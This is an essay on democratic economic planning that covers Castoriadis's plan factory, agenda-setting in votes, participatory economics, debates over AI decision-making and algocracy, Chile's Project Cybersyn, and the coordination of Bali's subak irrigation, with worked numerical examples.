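The table has no column for points, so residents can vote without first saying how many sessions a repair is worth. They can see that the third plan closes the clinic before they vote for it, whereas a survey answer such as "about double" could lead to the closure without their realizing it. After the vote, the nurses and repair crews would work out their own schedules.

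This improves on setting weights blind, but it gives a lot of agenda power to whoever draws up the table. Even counting only whole numbers of sessions and repairs, the town has 41 plans in which it couldn't add a session without losing a repair or add a repair without losing a session. The table lists three. It leaves out the plan with 20 sessions and 40 repairs, which might be the favourite of everyone who wants to put roofs first but keep the clinic open.

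The order of voting can matter as much as the list of plans. Suppose a third of the residents rank the plans clinic, mixed, repairs. Another third rank them mixed, repairs, clinic. The rest rank them repairs, clinic, mixed, because they would rather see one service done properly than two done partially. Two-thirds then prefer the clinic plan to the mixed one, two-thirds prefer the mixed plan to repairs, and two-thirds prefer repairs to the clinic plan. If the town votes on two plans and then puts the winner up against the third, the third plan always wins. A chair who knew the rankings could therefore choose the result by setting the order of the votes.

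Castoriadis saw at least part of this problem. Someone has to check the facts and frame the questions before a vote, and he called these tasks "deeply political". He gave them to a central assembly of delegates, whom workplaces could recall and whose meetings could be televised. But he also wrote that the planning offices would have no political role. That seems too strong, because their staff group hundreds of proposals into a handful of plans, and the option with 20 sessions could disappear in the process. Letting any assembly demand the figures for any feasible plan would help, and would probably be enough in the town. But a national economy has far too many feasible plans for anyone to read, so a few people would still do most of the selecting.

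### Planning without a menu

The American radicals Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel designed a system called *participatory economics*. Councils of workers propose what they will make and what they need for it, and councils of consumers propose what they want. The councils revise their own proposals over several rounds until the totals match, so nobody has to draft complete plans for a vote.

A round begins with a list of *indicative prices*, which are estimates of what goods, natural resources, and kinds of labour and equipment cost society. According to ZComm's *Participatory Allocation*, an "iteration facilitation board" works out the first list from the previous year's experience and what has changed since. The councils send in their proposals, and the board adds them up and raises the price of anything for which requests exceed supply. Each council then reconsiders its requests and offers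 in light of the new prices.

In Albert and Hahnel's *Looking Forward*, a consumers' council whose request is worth more than the national average can switch to cheaper things or justify the excess by offering to work more, drawing on savings, borrowing, or pointing to special circumstances. If it can do neither, and has no reason to expect better prices in later rounds, it comes under pressure to ask for less.

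How many rounds this takes depends heavily on how the board adjusts prices. Suppose repair crews offer 100 hours and neighbourhoods have set aside 1,400 credits for repairs. At 10 credits an hour, neighbourhoods request 140 hours, 40% too many. If the board raises the price by half that percentage, to 12, requests fall to 117 hours, and the same rule brings them down to 108, 104 and 102 in the next three rounds. If the board instead raises the price by twice the percentage, to 18, requests drop to 78 hours. That rule then returns the price to 10, and the cycle can repeat forever.

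With many goods, prices affect one another, which makes convergence harder to guarantee. Economists usually prove convergence by assuming *convexity*, which rules out economies of scale and choices that come only in large lumps, and *gross substitutability*, which means that when the price of one good rises, people want more of every other good. Albert and Hahnel acknowledge that these assumptions don't solve the problem in practice. They want flexible rules and experienced boards that can intervene, provided that this doesn't unduly bias the results. They would also limit how far councils may change their proposals from the third round on.

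The town example shows why such limits might be necessary. Suppose residents want 20 sessions and 40 repairs, and the workers propose whatever mix is worth most at the indicative prices. Once a repair is worth more than two sessions, their offer jumps from 40 sessions and 30 repairs to no sessions and 50 repairs. The plans in that range are equally valuable only when a repair is worth exactly two sessions, so that is the only price at which the workers have no reason to refuse what residents want. A board that changed the price in steps could easily keep skipping it.

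The evidence on convergence is thin. In *The Political Economy of Participatory Economics*, Albert and Hahnel suggested using computer simulations to find how many rounds it takes on average and how much that number varies. An early prototype used NetLogo, a program for simulating many interacting agents, but NetLogo doesn't easily scale to more goods or councils. In *Parecon*, Albert takes a worked example through to a seventh round, but an author's example can show only how the procedure is supposed to work, without the arguments and deadlines that real councils would have.

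Participatory economics reduces plan-writers' power to set the agenda, because each council starts from its own proposal. Some of that power passes to the facilitation board, which chooses the initial prices, the size of each adjustment and when to intervene. The board resembles Lange's planning board, with the important difference that councils, rather than managers, respond to the prices.

### If the allocator were better

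Castoriadis gave a practical reason for making this effort. He argued that a firm that makes managers of 50 people out of a thousand and treats the other 950 as cogs loses most of the initiative it could have had, and its managers then spend much of their time dealing with the resentment. People also work more willingly on a plan they chose. These are claims about results, so an AI allocator that produced good enough results could in principle outweigh them, and the effort might then seem pointless.

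Castoriadis's other answer was that even choosing who will decide falls short of deciding for oneself. On that view, a town that votes to hand its budget to an excellent program has still given up deciding for itself, whatever the results.

The legal philosopher John Danaher makes a more cautious case in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By *algocracy* he means government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, not computers seizing power. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. He models this on David Estlund's argument against *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if such people existed, everyone else would be owed reasons they could understand.

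Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where a program puts goods wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the program. He thinks citizens need to understand more than this about a system with coercive power over them, and must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions. Castoriadis wanted to reduce the economy to a few clear propositions, but those alone wouldn't meet Danaher's standard, because a resident who sees only them can't discover that the file lists three hours for a repair that takes two. To meet it, the plan factory would have to show its coefficients to anyone who asked. That is feasible with linear equations, but much less so with a machine-learning system whose own programmers can't explain its outputs.

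Danaher judges procedures partly by their outcomes, so he doesn't conclude that participation should always take priority. He accepts that algorithms may catch more tax evaders and, if people build them carefully, show less bias than officials. But he finds no easy way to combine these benefits with those of participation. Human reviewers would have to rely on experts, which would bring back epistocracy. He considers giving every citizen an AI assistant, but points to the human–computer chess teams of the time, in which strong players could weaken their team by second-guessing the machine. An assembly with an AI adviser might likewise learn to defer to it.

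Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't wrong in itself. Human rulers who hide their reasons violate duties they owe the public, but an algorithm doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that has such duties. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a different basis for their objection, not that algocracy is legitimate. Castoriadis arguably offers one, since his objection would apply even if an allocator's decisions were perfectly explained, as long as nobody could outvote it.

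In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) makes a careful case for delegating policymaking to AI. He asks readers not to assume that democracy is the right answer, so that its supporters have to show what is good about it. He argues that a society should adopt the policies that best serve its fundamental values, and that if AI becomes better than people at finding those policies, people should use it to make them.

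Sætra tests this with an imaginary "magical decision box" and five objections: people may need political activity to flourish, decisions may lack legitimacy without participation, it may be wrong for machines to make moral choices, their reasoning may be impossible to follow, and nobody may be accountable for it. He finds none of these decisive, as long as people control the direction and basic goals of society and the system has working controls and a backup. He thinks such a technocracy might even revive participation, since politics would be about values. But according to a University of Oslo summary of his work, people who care about human involvement might need new and stronger defences of it.

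The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Castoriadis was happy to let a computer set the tonnage of coal, which he called a purely technical task, once people had chosen the final targets. Sætra also leaves the goals to people. The main question is whether people can settle their goals before they see the plans. Castoriadis thought they couldn't, because workers can't judge a target until they know what it would mean for them, so he expected a constant back-and-forth. The town example supports him, since a tiny change in the weight on repairs decides whether the town has a clinic. Sætra himself accepts that technical questions are also political.

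A defender of Sætra's box could let it show people the consequences and allow them to revise their goals. That would bring it close to a plan factory, but the box would still carry out its own choice unless someone used the controls, while in the plan factory nothing happens until people choose a plan. This difference hardly matters for coal tonnages, but residents have a good reason to want the last word on the clinic.

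### Who has the time, and who loses the vote

Self-management on this scale takes many hours. Castoriadis suggested a general assembly of one or two days a month in every workplace. With about 21 working days in a month, that is 5 to 10% of everyone's working time. Delegates to factory councils would spend another one or two half-days a week in meetings, and delegates to the central assembly about two days a week.

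Castoriadis replied that firms would need fewer supervisors, that the plan factory would cut the decisions down to a few that people could grasp, and that large meetings needn't drag on. In strike meetings, he argued, two or three positions come up, people exchange arguments, and they soon decide. He also cited large bakeries in Budapest that workers ran well during and just after the 1956 uprising. But people care most about meetings during a strike or an uprising, so these examples don't show that they would still attend in the tenth year of routine planning. Castoriadis conceded that people can exercise power only if they want to. If most stop coming, the few who still do will approve whatever the plan factory sends, much as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal does.

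Some people couldn't attend workplace councils at all. Solidarity admits in its preface that, as long as millions of women have to stay at home, these councils will badly under-represent them. In the town, the nurses and the roofers would have assemblies, but a retired patient might not. Castoriadis allowed for councils based on where people live, but insisted that only workers' councils should hold power over production. That seems like a mistake for services such as a clinic, whose patients have as much at stake as its staff.

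Outvoted minorities are a harder problem. People can choose their own shirts whatever the majority prefers, but public services still depend on the majority. If 51% vote for 50 repairs, the other 49% lose the clinic, and they may lose it again next month. A vote for 30 repairs also doesn't settle whose roofs the crews should fix. Castoriadis accepted that workers' councils might have to restrict political groups that were trying to abolish them, and might at first give peasants a smaller voice. He recognised that such restrictions could destroy self-management, and offered no general rule for avoiding this.

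Small groups fare better under Albert and Hahnel's system. A neighbourhood can get something unusual without winning a national vote, as long as its whole request stays near the average. But a neighbourhood with many sick people would have to plead special circumstances, and other people would judge its plea.

### False reports and missing knowledge

Equal pay prevents workers from earning more by overstating how long their work takes, but they can still do so to work less. If the town's repair crews claim that each repair takes three hours, and sessions and repairs count equally, the plan that looks best assigns them about 17 repairs in 51 hours. They can finish in 34 hours and keep the other 17 hours for themselves.

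Castoriadis expected people to behave differently once they set their own targets, which is more a hope than a safeguard. His more useful idea was to rotate workers between jobs, and between the workplaces that make things and those that use them. For example, a clinic porter who has spent a month with the roofers knows how long a roof takes. He also distrusted perfect figures. If Soviet factories had really met exactly 100% of their targets year after year, as reported, it would have meant that nobody had had a new idea. Albert and Hahnel say that safeguards against deliberate sabotage of the planning system might be necessary, especially in the early years, but that every economy faces this danger.

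Honest reports might still leave out too much, which is Hayek's knowledge problem. Castoriadis's best reply is that the plan fixes quantities and leaves methods to the people doing the work. A roofer's feel for rotten timber never has to reach the computer. Factories could propose new products, suppliers and users could deal with each other directly, and the plan factory would revise its figures every day. (Chile's Project Cybersyn later tried to bring factory data to a central computer.)

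This works less well when something suddenly becomes scarce. Castoriadis wanted the normal price of a good to reflect only the labour that went into it, directly or through its materials and equipment. If a price stayed higher than that, he took this to mean that the planners had made too little of the good. Suppose a tin mine floods and nobody can produce more tin. Either the price returns to its labour value, and shoppers have no reason to save tin, or it stays high and breaks his rule. Albert and Hahnel avoid this problem because their indicative prices cover natural resources as well as labour. A shortage of tin would raise its price in the next round, and councils would ask for less.

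## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971–1973

Castoriadis only described his plan factory, but in the early 1970s Chile's socialist government began connecting real factories to a central computer. The project was called Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". Its designers wanted the state to manage its industries while each factory still largely ran itself. They had less than two years, so we can learn more from the project about how engineers and officials handled the tension between these aims than about whether the full system would have worked.

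Salvador Allende became president in November 1970 and began taking the main industries into public ownership. By the end of 1971, the state owned all the major mining companies and 68 other large firms. The historian Eden Medina writes in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014, the Spanish version of an earlier article) that the growing public sector soon became very hard to manage. Workers took over some factories themselves, occasionally against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms seized in the first year were on the government's list of firms to nationalize. The government appointed a manager, called an *interventor*, to each firm. The governing parties divided these jobs among themselves, so some interventors weren't qualified, and workers sometimes ignored those from rival parties.

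Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at Corfo, the state development corporation in charge of nationalisation. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to running companies. Flores knew Beer's books from his student days, when he had worked for Beer's consultancy in Chile. Beer arrived that November for a fee of $500 a day.

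Beer explained his plan to Allende on 12 November. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the top level of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." Medina (2012) notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that this story comes from Beer's memory, though the interpreter later confirmed it. The remark depends on the president and the people wanting the same thing. Allende had also said that firms would have to carry out production plans set by the government, so the state would choose the goals.

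### Four parts and one computer

The state computer agency owned four mainframes and could offer the project time on only one. But according to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's book, the telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed. A telex machine sends typed messages over a telephone line or radio link. Beer therefore designed a network in which factories would send their figures by telex to a single computer in Santiago.

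This network, called Cybernet, was the first of the project's four parts. Beer's early reports described it as a tool for controlling the economy in real time, but each firm sent its data only once a day, and the team had trouble getting managers to remember to send it.

The second part, Cyberstride, was software that detected unusual figures. Engineers chose roughly five indicators for each factory, such as the energy or raw materials it used. They also tracked the share of workers who were absent, as a measure of "social unease". The software used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probabilities of different explanations as new data arrive. After a bad day at a factory, it estimated how likely output was to return to normal, stay at the new level or keep falling.

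CHECO, the third part, was a model of the whole Chilean economy on which officials could try out policies. A team in England did most of the work on it. When the modellers tested it against national statistics, the results were poor, and Beer's team blamed the delay in collecting the statistics. CHECO never got past the experimental stage.

The fourth part was the operations room, which appears in most pictures of the project. It had a set of wall screens and seven fibreglass chairs with buttons in the armrests. Projectors behind the screens showed slides that designers had drawn by hand. Allende sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button on 30 December 1972, but the room was a prototype and never went into service.

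By May 1973, 26.7% of the nationalised firms had joined the system to some extent, and these firms brought in half of the sector's revenue. The telex network was the only part of the system that the government used regularly. From late 1972 until September 1973, Corfo staff used its messages to write a daily report on production, transport and trouble spots. The data were a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months to arrive.

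Cybersyn was meant to alert people when something had gone wrong, not to calculate prices or an optimal plan, so it couldn't settle the calculation debate between Lange and Hayek.

### How an alarm was supposed to travel

Beer based the project on his Viable System Model, which describes how an organisation can survive in a changing environment. He took the idea from the human nervous system. In a firm, the model has five levels: the separate plants, the channels that carry information between them and upwards, the operations manager, a group that plans for the future, and a top level that sets the direction. The first three deal with daily work, and the top two intervene in production only when the others can't cope. Beer thought the same pattern repeated at every scale, from a workshop up to a nation.

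He called an alarm an *algedonic signal*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Suppose a textile mill normally makes between 900 and 1,100 metres of cloth a day, and its manager has five days to deal with a problem (these figures are invented). The alarm would go through these steps:

1. On Monday the mill makes 700 metres and reports this to Santiago by telex.
2. Cyberstride checks the figure against the accepted range and flags it. It would have discarded a figure of 950.
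3. The mill's interventor alone receives an alert. He can fix the problem however he likes.
4. If output recovers within the five days, the alert goes no further.
5. If it doesn't, the Cyberstride team notifies the textile committee at Corfo.
6. If the committee can't solve the problem either, the alert goes to Corfo's general management. For a very difficult problem, these managers would meet the most senior officials in the operations room, where they could move resources or change the plan.

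Beer argued that this gave firms almost complete control over their own operations, while still letting the state step in when a problem was serious. It also eased Hayek's knowledge problem, because the interventor didn't have to explain to officials in Santiago how to repair a loom. They needed to know only if he had failed to repair it. They also had fewer reports to read, so they had more time for the important ones.

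A factory's freedom would depend partly on how long it had to fix a problem before the problem went to the committee. Suppose mills fix 50 out of 100 problems within a day and 95 within a week. Under a one-week limit, 5 problems would reach the committee, but under a one-day limit 50 would, and the committee would in effect become a second manager.

The other is the accepted range. If a figure varies around its average in a bell curve, a range of two standard deviations on either side flags about 5% of ordinary days, and a range of one flags about 32%. A mill that reports five unrelated figures would get at least one false alarm on 21% of days under the wide range and 85% under the narrow one.

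Engineers and scientists from Corfo and the state technology institute chose the indicators and the time limits. Beer called the choice of time limits "designing freedom".

The alarm procedure may never have operated as Beer designed it. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina in 2002 that his office received the firms' data every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results straight to Corfo's control room without first notifying the interventors. He was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but he was in a good position to know. If he was right, Corfo learned of Monday's problem at the mill before the mill had any time to fix it.

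### The strike of October 1972

The telex network proved useful in an emergency it was not designed for. In October 1972, 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government, with substantial funding from the United States. They refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials, and blocked roads. Other business associations joined them and locked out their workers.

Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace, where the president and his ministers would sit with party leaders and representatives of the national labour federation. Telex machines connected it to other centres for sectors such as transport, energy and food supplies. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned from them which roads were open, where the trucks were, and who was running out of fuel. An energy official at Corfo later recalled that the network let the government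 coordinate 200 loyal trucks against the 40,000 on strike.

The strike ended on 2 November. According to Medina, Cybersyn staff and outsiders who used the network agree that it helped the government survive. It's hard to say how much it helped, because the government also made political concessions and brought three senior military officers into the cabinet. The network's use is well documented and was fairly simple. People sent messages quickly, and other people decided what to do about them. The government didn't need an economic model to find out that a road was blocked, and the operations room wasn't finished yet.

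When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, the network again located trucks and open roads, but couldn't stop people from attacking the vehicles. Flores had by then lost much of his faith in the larger project. He still thought Cybersyn was useful, but it could do nothing about runaway inflation, falling copper prices, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of a coup.

Admirers and critics of Cybersyn have both tended to mistake the plans for a working system. Crooked Timber's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* credits Beer with reforming Chile's economy by running Cybersyn. Reason's hostile *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) says soldiers found the operations room inside the presidential palace, and describes it as the center of a scheme that let powerful men direct production in real time. Three days before the coup, Allende did ask for the room to be moved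 to the palace, but the move never happened. Raúl Espejo, the project's director, makes a claim that is easier to defend in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (2015), where he describes Cybersyn as having offered a "vision" for national governance.

### Who built the factory models

Before Cyberstride could check a factory's figures, somebody had to draw a model of the factory, showing what went in, what came out and which quantities to watch. The person who draws such a model decides what counts as a problem. A manager might track output per worker, for instance, while the workers might prefer to track accidents.

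Beer wanted workers to model their own plants. He said there was "no-one better qualified to model a plant" than someone who spent his life working in it. The engineers had explicit instructions to develop the models with workers' committees, but Medina found that they often did the opposite. Some condescended to the workers, and others ignored them and dealt only with management. *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) quotes a New Yorker article in which another engineer called the process "fairly technocratic" and "top down", and said that it didn't involve talking to the person at the spinning machine. Most workers knew nothing about the system, and the training courses the team prepared ended before they could show results.

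Workers at at least one factory did benefit from Cybersyn. At Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, the interventor, a manager appointed by the state, reported that charts of the main production figures motivated the employees. They used the figures to argue for bonuses and to promote collective output over individual results. This suggests that the data could strengthen workers' bargaining position if they were allowed to see it. But their access depended on the interventor, and Mademsa dropped all its work on Cybersyn when that manager left.

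The team also planned simple operations rooms for the factories, with blackboards instead of screens, where workers could follow production and take part in decisions. These would have brought Cybersyn closer to self-management than anything the team built. The main room was less promising for self-management. Beer assumed that the men using it wouldn't know how to type, so he replaced the keyboard with large buttons to remove "the girl" between them and the machinery. He thought this would also make the room suitable for workers' committees. Medina thinks the design reflected assumptions that men would keep power and that "workers" meant people on the factory floor, not the secretaries.

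Cybersyn fell well short of self-management. The state set the goals, engineers chose the data and the alarm limits, and interventors and Corfo officials made the decisions. Workers who had occupied their factories against the president's wishes had exercised more control than Cybersyn gave them.

A workers' committee could have used a daily record of output and absences to show that a shortage of parts was holding up production, while a ministry could have used it to find out which factory was about to strike. Medina's essay *The Cybersyn Revolution* (Jacobin, 2015) draws lessons from the project for present-day technology. *Project Cybersin* (2020) quotes her criticism that Beer hadn't considered how workers could lose power if the political situation changed once their knowledge was in the software. A mill's managers have less reason to consult an experienced weaver once a model contains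 her knowledge.

### The charge of technocracy

The press attacked the project in January 1973. Britain's Observer ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and claimed that a secret system now controlled the entire economy. The Chilean magazine Ercilla wrote about Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and the right-wing Qué Pasa said that the government "Controls Us by Computer". Medina calls the Observer's account damaging and untrue, and it doesn't fit a network that had trouble collecting one set of figures a day. Two other British publications, New Scientist and Science for People, made the fairer criticism that the system was too centralised.

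Beer replied in a lecture that February that he was "making the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", and that his systems were "people's tools", designed in consultation with Chilean workers. This seems an honest description of his intentions, but it doesn't match what the engineers were doing in the factories. Beer came to see the problem himself. He wrote to Allende and circulated a report, urging that workers learn to build the models instead of turning to experts.

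Beer also suggested putting meters in a sample of homes so that people could signal whether they approved of a political speech on television. He hoped this would lead the government to respond to public demands instead of repressing them. But the viewers would have had no power to decide anything, so they would have reached only level one on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of democratic control.

Beer's team didn't fully share his politics. Espejo wrote to him in May 1973 that ideological problems were secondary in the short term, and that good economic solutions would dismantle the bureaucracy. But an engineer who had modelled textile factories told Beer that he hadn't met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that people accepted the work only as a way to make traditional management more efficient. He thought it might even increase the bureaucracy.

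Another objection would apply even if the engineers had followed every instruction. Fifth Estate's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2015), an anarchist review of Medina's book, calls the promised autonomy a "sleight-of-hand trick" because people may do as they wish only as long as the state can easily neutralise the effects. Beer's model does work this way. He accepted that a division must sometimes give up what it needs for the sake of others, and held that only the top level could resolve such conflicts. But it's hard to see how an economy could do without some arrangement of this kind. If the textile mill stops, the shirt factories soon stop too, and their workers have a reasonable claim to be heard. The objection is stronger against the choice of who intervenes, since a council of delegates from the mills and the shirt factories could have done what Beer assigned to officials at Corfo.

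Rod Thomas, of Newcastle Business School, defends the project on different grounds. He thinks critics of the Viable System Model have been imprecise about freedom, and he applies a test from political philosophy to the people in charge. He concludes that Allende's government wasn't hostile to political freedom or democracy. That may well be right, but a safeguard that depends on who is in charge lasts only while they stay in power. Beer knew that his methods could also reinforce fascist control. In 1973, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. In a report that April, he warned that if a government took the invention apart and used only some of the tools, those tools could become "instruments of oppression".

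### Who could change the rule

The escalation rule limited central power more directly than any other part of Cybersyn, but the centre could change it. Corfo could have cut the mill's five days to one, or narrowed the range until nearly every day produced an alarm. It could also have told the programmers to send everything to headquarters, which Benadof remembered them doing. None of this would have required new equipment or the mill's agreement. The daily figures were already in Santiago, so the rule restricted only who would be told about them and when.

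There were stronger ways to protect the mill. It could have kept its own figures and reported only the problems it had failed to fix, but this would have been difficult because the project had only one computer, and the government would have lost its daily summary. An easier option was to require the factory workers' consent before anyone shortened the time limit, and to publish every change.

The October 1972 strike is a difficult case for any such protection because the government needed to know at once where the fuel was. Waiting five days for each factory to sort out its own shortage could have been disastrous. Without an exception for emergencies, the rule would probably have been abandoned in the first one. But an exception also needs an end date that the people using it can't extend themselves, because the Allende government was never really out of danger after the strike.

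The military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Officers questioned members of the project about how it worked but soon lost interest, and one soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. Within two years the new regime had adopted a plan to privatise most of the firms that Allende had nationalised, so it had little use for a system to manage them. Beer had feared that a dictatorship would take over his tools. This didn't happen in Chile, but nothing in the tools' design would have stopped it.

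## Rice irrigation and the water temples of Bali

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali had much more control over the rules they worked under than a Chilean factory, which couldn't stop Corfo from changing its rules. The farmers' irrigation associations date from the 11th century and seem to have set their own planting schedules for most of the time since. In the 1970s the government took that power away for some years, with bad results. An anthropologist and an ecologist later built a computer model to explain to officials what the old schedules had been doing. The farmers went back to managing their own irrigation, now using a computer for advice.

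Each association, called a *subak*, consists of farmers whose fields draw on the same water source. A subak usually has 50 to 400 farmers, often from several villages (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017, *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*). Water flows downhill through the terraces, so farmers upstream can take it first. Because Bali is close to the equator, farmers can plant at almost any time of year. A field needs the most water at the start, when the dry ground has to soak, so an agreement on planting dates also decides when each farmer gets water.

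If neighbouring farmers plant on different dates, they don't all need that first soaking at once. But some field nearby always has rice growing in it, so rats, insects and plant diseases move from one crop to the next. If the farmers plant, harvest and leave their fields empty at the same time, the pests starve. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, report pest losses of around 1% with synchronised harvests and more than 50% with continual cropping. However, a whole valley planting together may need more water than the river carries.

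### Why an upstream farmer would share

Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream of the other, who each choose between two planting dates. A full harvest counts as 1. If they choose the same date, the upstream farmer takes all the water he needs, and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop. If they choose different dates, both have enough water but each loses a share ρ to pests. Suppose that δ is 0.4:

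| Choice | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant together | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Plant apart, severe pests (ρ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Plant apart, moderate pests (ρ = 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Plant apart, few pests (ρ = 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

When pests are severe enough that ρ is at least as large as δ, both farmers do better by planting together, even though one of them is short of water. They only have to agree on a date, and neither can gain by breaking that agreement.

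With moderate pests, the downstream farmer would rather plant at different times, while the upstream farmer still wants to plant at the same time. In the only equilibrium, both pick dates at random and harvest an average of 0.85 upstream and 0.65 downstream. The upstream farmer can improve on this by letting some water through. If he accepts 0.12 of the 0.4 loss, they harvest 0.88 and 0.72, and the downstream farmer no longer has a reason to plant at a different time. Such a deal is possible as long as ρ is more than half of δ. If pests do less damage, the upstream farmer gains too little from sharing water.

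When the farmers in the model have no deal, raising the pest loss from 0.3 to 0.5 moves them from guessing to planting together. Their total harvest rises from 1.5 to 1.6, but the downstream farmer's harvest falls from 0.65 to 0.6. A program that maximised only the total harvest could therefore raise it by increasing the number of pests.

There is some evidence that real farmers see the problem this way. In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Those at the top of a subak worried about both roughly equally, while those lower down worried almost entirely about water. Where one subak took most of its water from another, the upstream subak was more concerned about pests. Recordings of meetings between the heads of subaks also suggest that the subaks synchronised more in years with many pests and less in years with little rain. These findings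 fit the model but don't rule out that religion or family ties also make people share, a possibility Lansing and Miller don't deny.

### How the farmers choose a date

Each subak chooses its schedule by consensus at a meeting. Subaks that share a river also have to coordinate, which they do through a network of temples dedicated to farming gods and the Goddess of the Lake. At the Manuaba weir, for example, ten subaks farm 350 hectares. They belong to two smaller temples and one larger one, where their representatives meet once a year to choose a cropping pattern.

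The temple at the crater lake of Mount Batur ranks above these regional temples. It isn't entirely clear how much its priests decide. In a teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, farmers follow a calendar that the temple and the local subaks set. Brooks and colleagues describe the temple as guiding when planting starts, while elected subak leaders settle the details lower down. In this second account, the priests are closer to advisers.

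Lansing and Miller argue that the temples need no power to punish anyone, because farmers who want to plant together will follow any date they have agreed on. That may be true of a whole subak, but it's less true of one farmer, who can improve his own crop by taking a little extra water at night, with hardly any effect on the valley's pests. Upstream farmers admit to being tempted. Subaks therefore fine members who steal water or miss meetings and work assignments, and they can cut off a member's water or expel him. Although the farmers employ no planners, coordinating through the temples still takes a good deal of each household's time and money for ceremonies.

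### When the government set the schedule

In the early 1970s Indonesia struggled to feed its growing population, so it turned to the *Green Revolution*, a package of high-yielding crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required Balinese farmers to grow the new rice two or three times a year. Subaks had to give up the right to set their own schedules. By 1977, farmers had planted 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali with the new varieties.

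Harvests rose at first. Within two years, agricultural and irrigation workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", according to *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017). Officials responded with new seeds. IR-36 resisted the brown planthopper, an insect that had been destroying the crop, but soon proved vulnerable to a virus. Its replacement resisted the virus but was vulnerable to a fungus. Output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly everything to pests. In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed continuous and uncoordinated planting. Harvests began to recover when farmers went back to coordinating their planting, as the Asian Development Bank's own evaluators acknowledged in 1992.

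The same policy looked very successful from the capital. The review *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* reports that average national yields rose from 2 to 4.5 tons per hectare during the 1970s and 1980s. Indonesia had been the world's largest rice importer in the 1960s and was self-sufficient by 1984. A ministry that watched only the national total could have missed what was happening in Bali, or decided that the national gains justified the harm there.

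According to the review, routine spraying and dependence on a few rice varieties also cause pest problems. In Bali the government changed the seeds, chemicals and schedules together, so it is hard to tell how much damage each caused. The recovery after farmers resumed synchronised planting is better evidence that schedules mattered, but nobody kept a comparable group of farms on the government's schedule to see whether they would have recovered too.

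### The simulation of two rivers

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing had been studying the temples when farmers began telling him about their failed crops. He and the ecologist James Kremer built a model of 172 subaks on two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu, and published it in 1993. The model calculated rainfall and river flow by season and elevation, the growth of different kinds of rice, and how pests multiplied and spread between fields.

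They used it to compare seven ways of managing the water, ranging from one schedule for all 172 subaks to a separate schedule for each. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a January 1994 Boston Globe article reprinted by the International Water Management Institute, reports the results. When every subak planted independently, pests eventually destroyed up to 100% of the crop. The temples' arrangement, in which groups of subaks planted together, best combined high yields, few pests and efficient water use. This was true for both the traditional rice and the new varieties, so the government could have introduced its seeds without abolishing the schedules.

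Lansing and Kremer then asked whether such groups could form without anyone designing them. They started the simulated subaks on random schedules. At the end of each simulated year, every subak compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and, if the best of them had done better, copied that neighbour's schedule. Within ten simulated years the schedules settled into blocks that matched the real temple groups. Harvests also became more equal as cooperation spread. When Lansing and Kremer made pests less harmful, the subaks hardly coordinated, as the two-farmer game would predict.

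The correlation between predicted and actual yields across two harvests in 1989 was around 0.90, so the model accounted for about 81% of the variation. That is a good fit, though two harvests in one year are a small test. The fit is also better evidence for how the model treats water and pests than for how it treats farmers. It doesn't show that real subaks choose schedules by copying their neighbours.

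Lansing and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2017, with 10,000 farms on a square grid and four possible schedules. A farm's harvest is

*H* = 5 − *a*/(0.1 + *p*) − *bw*

Here *p* is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, *w* is the share of all farms on it, and *a* and *b* set how much pests and water shortages reduce the harvest. In one run *a* was 0.5 and *b* was 9.6. If every farm chooses its schedule at random, *p* and *w* are both about 0.25, and a farm harvests about 1.17. If the farms form blocks that share a schedule, *p* is 1 but *w* is still 0.25, and the harvest rises to about 2.15. Such blocks appear within ten harvests if each farm just copies its most successful neighbour.

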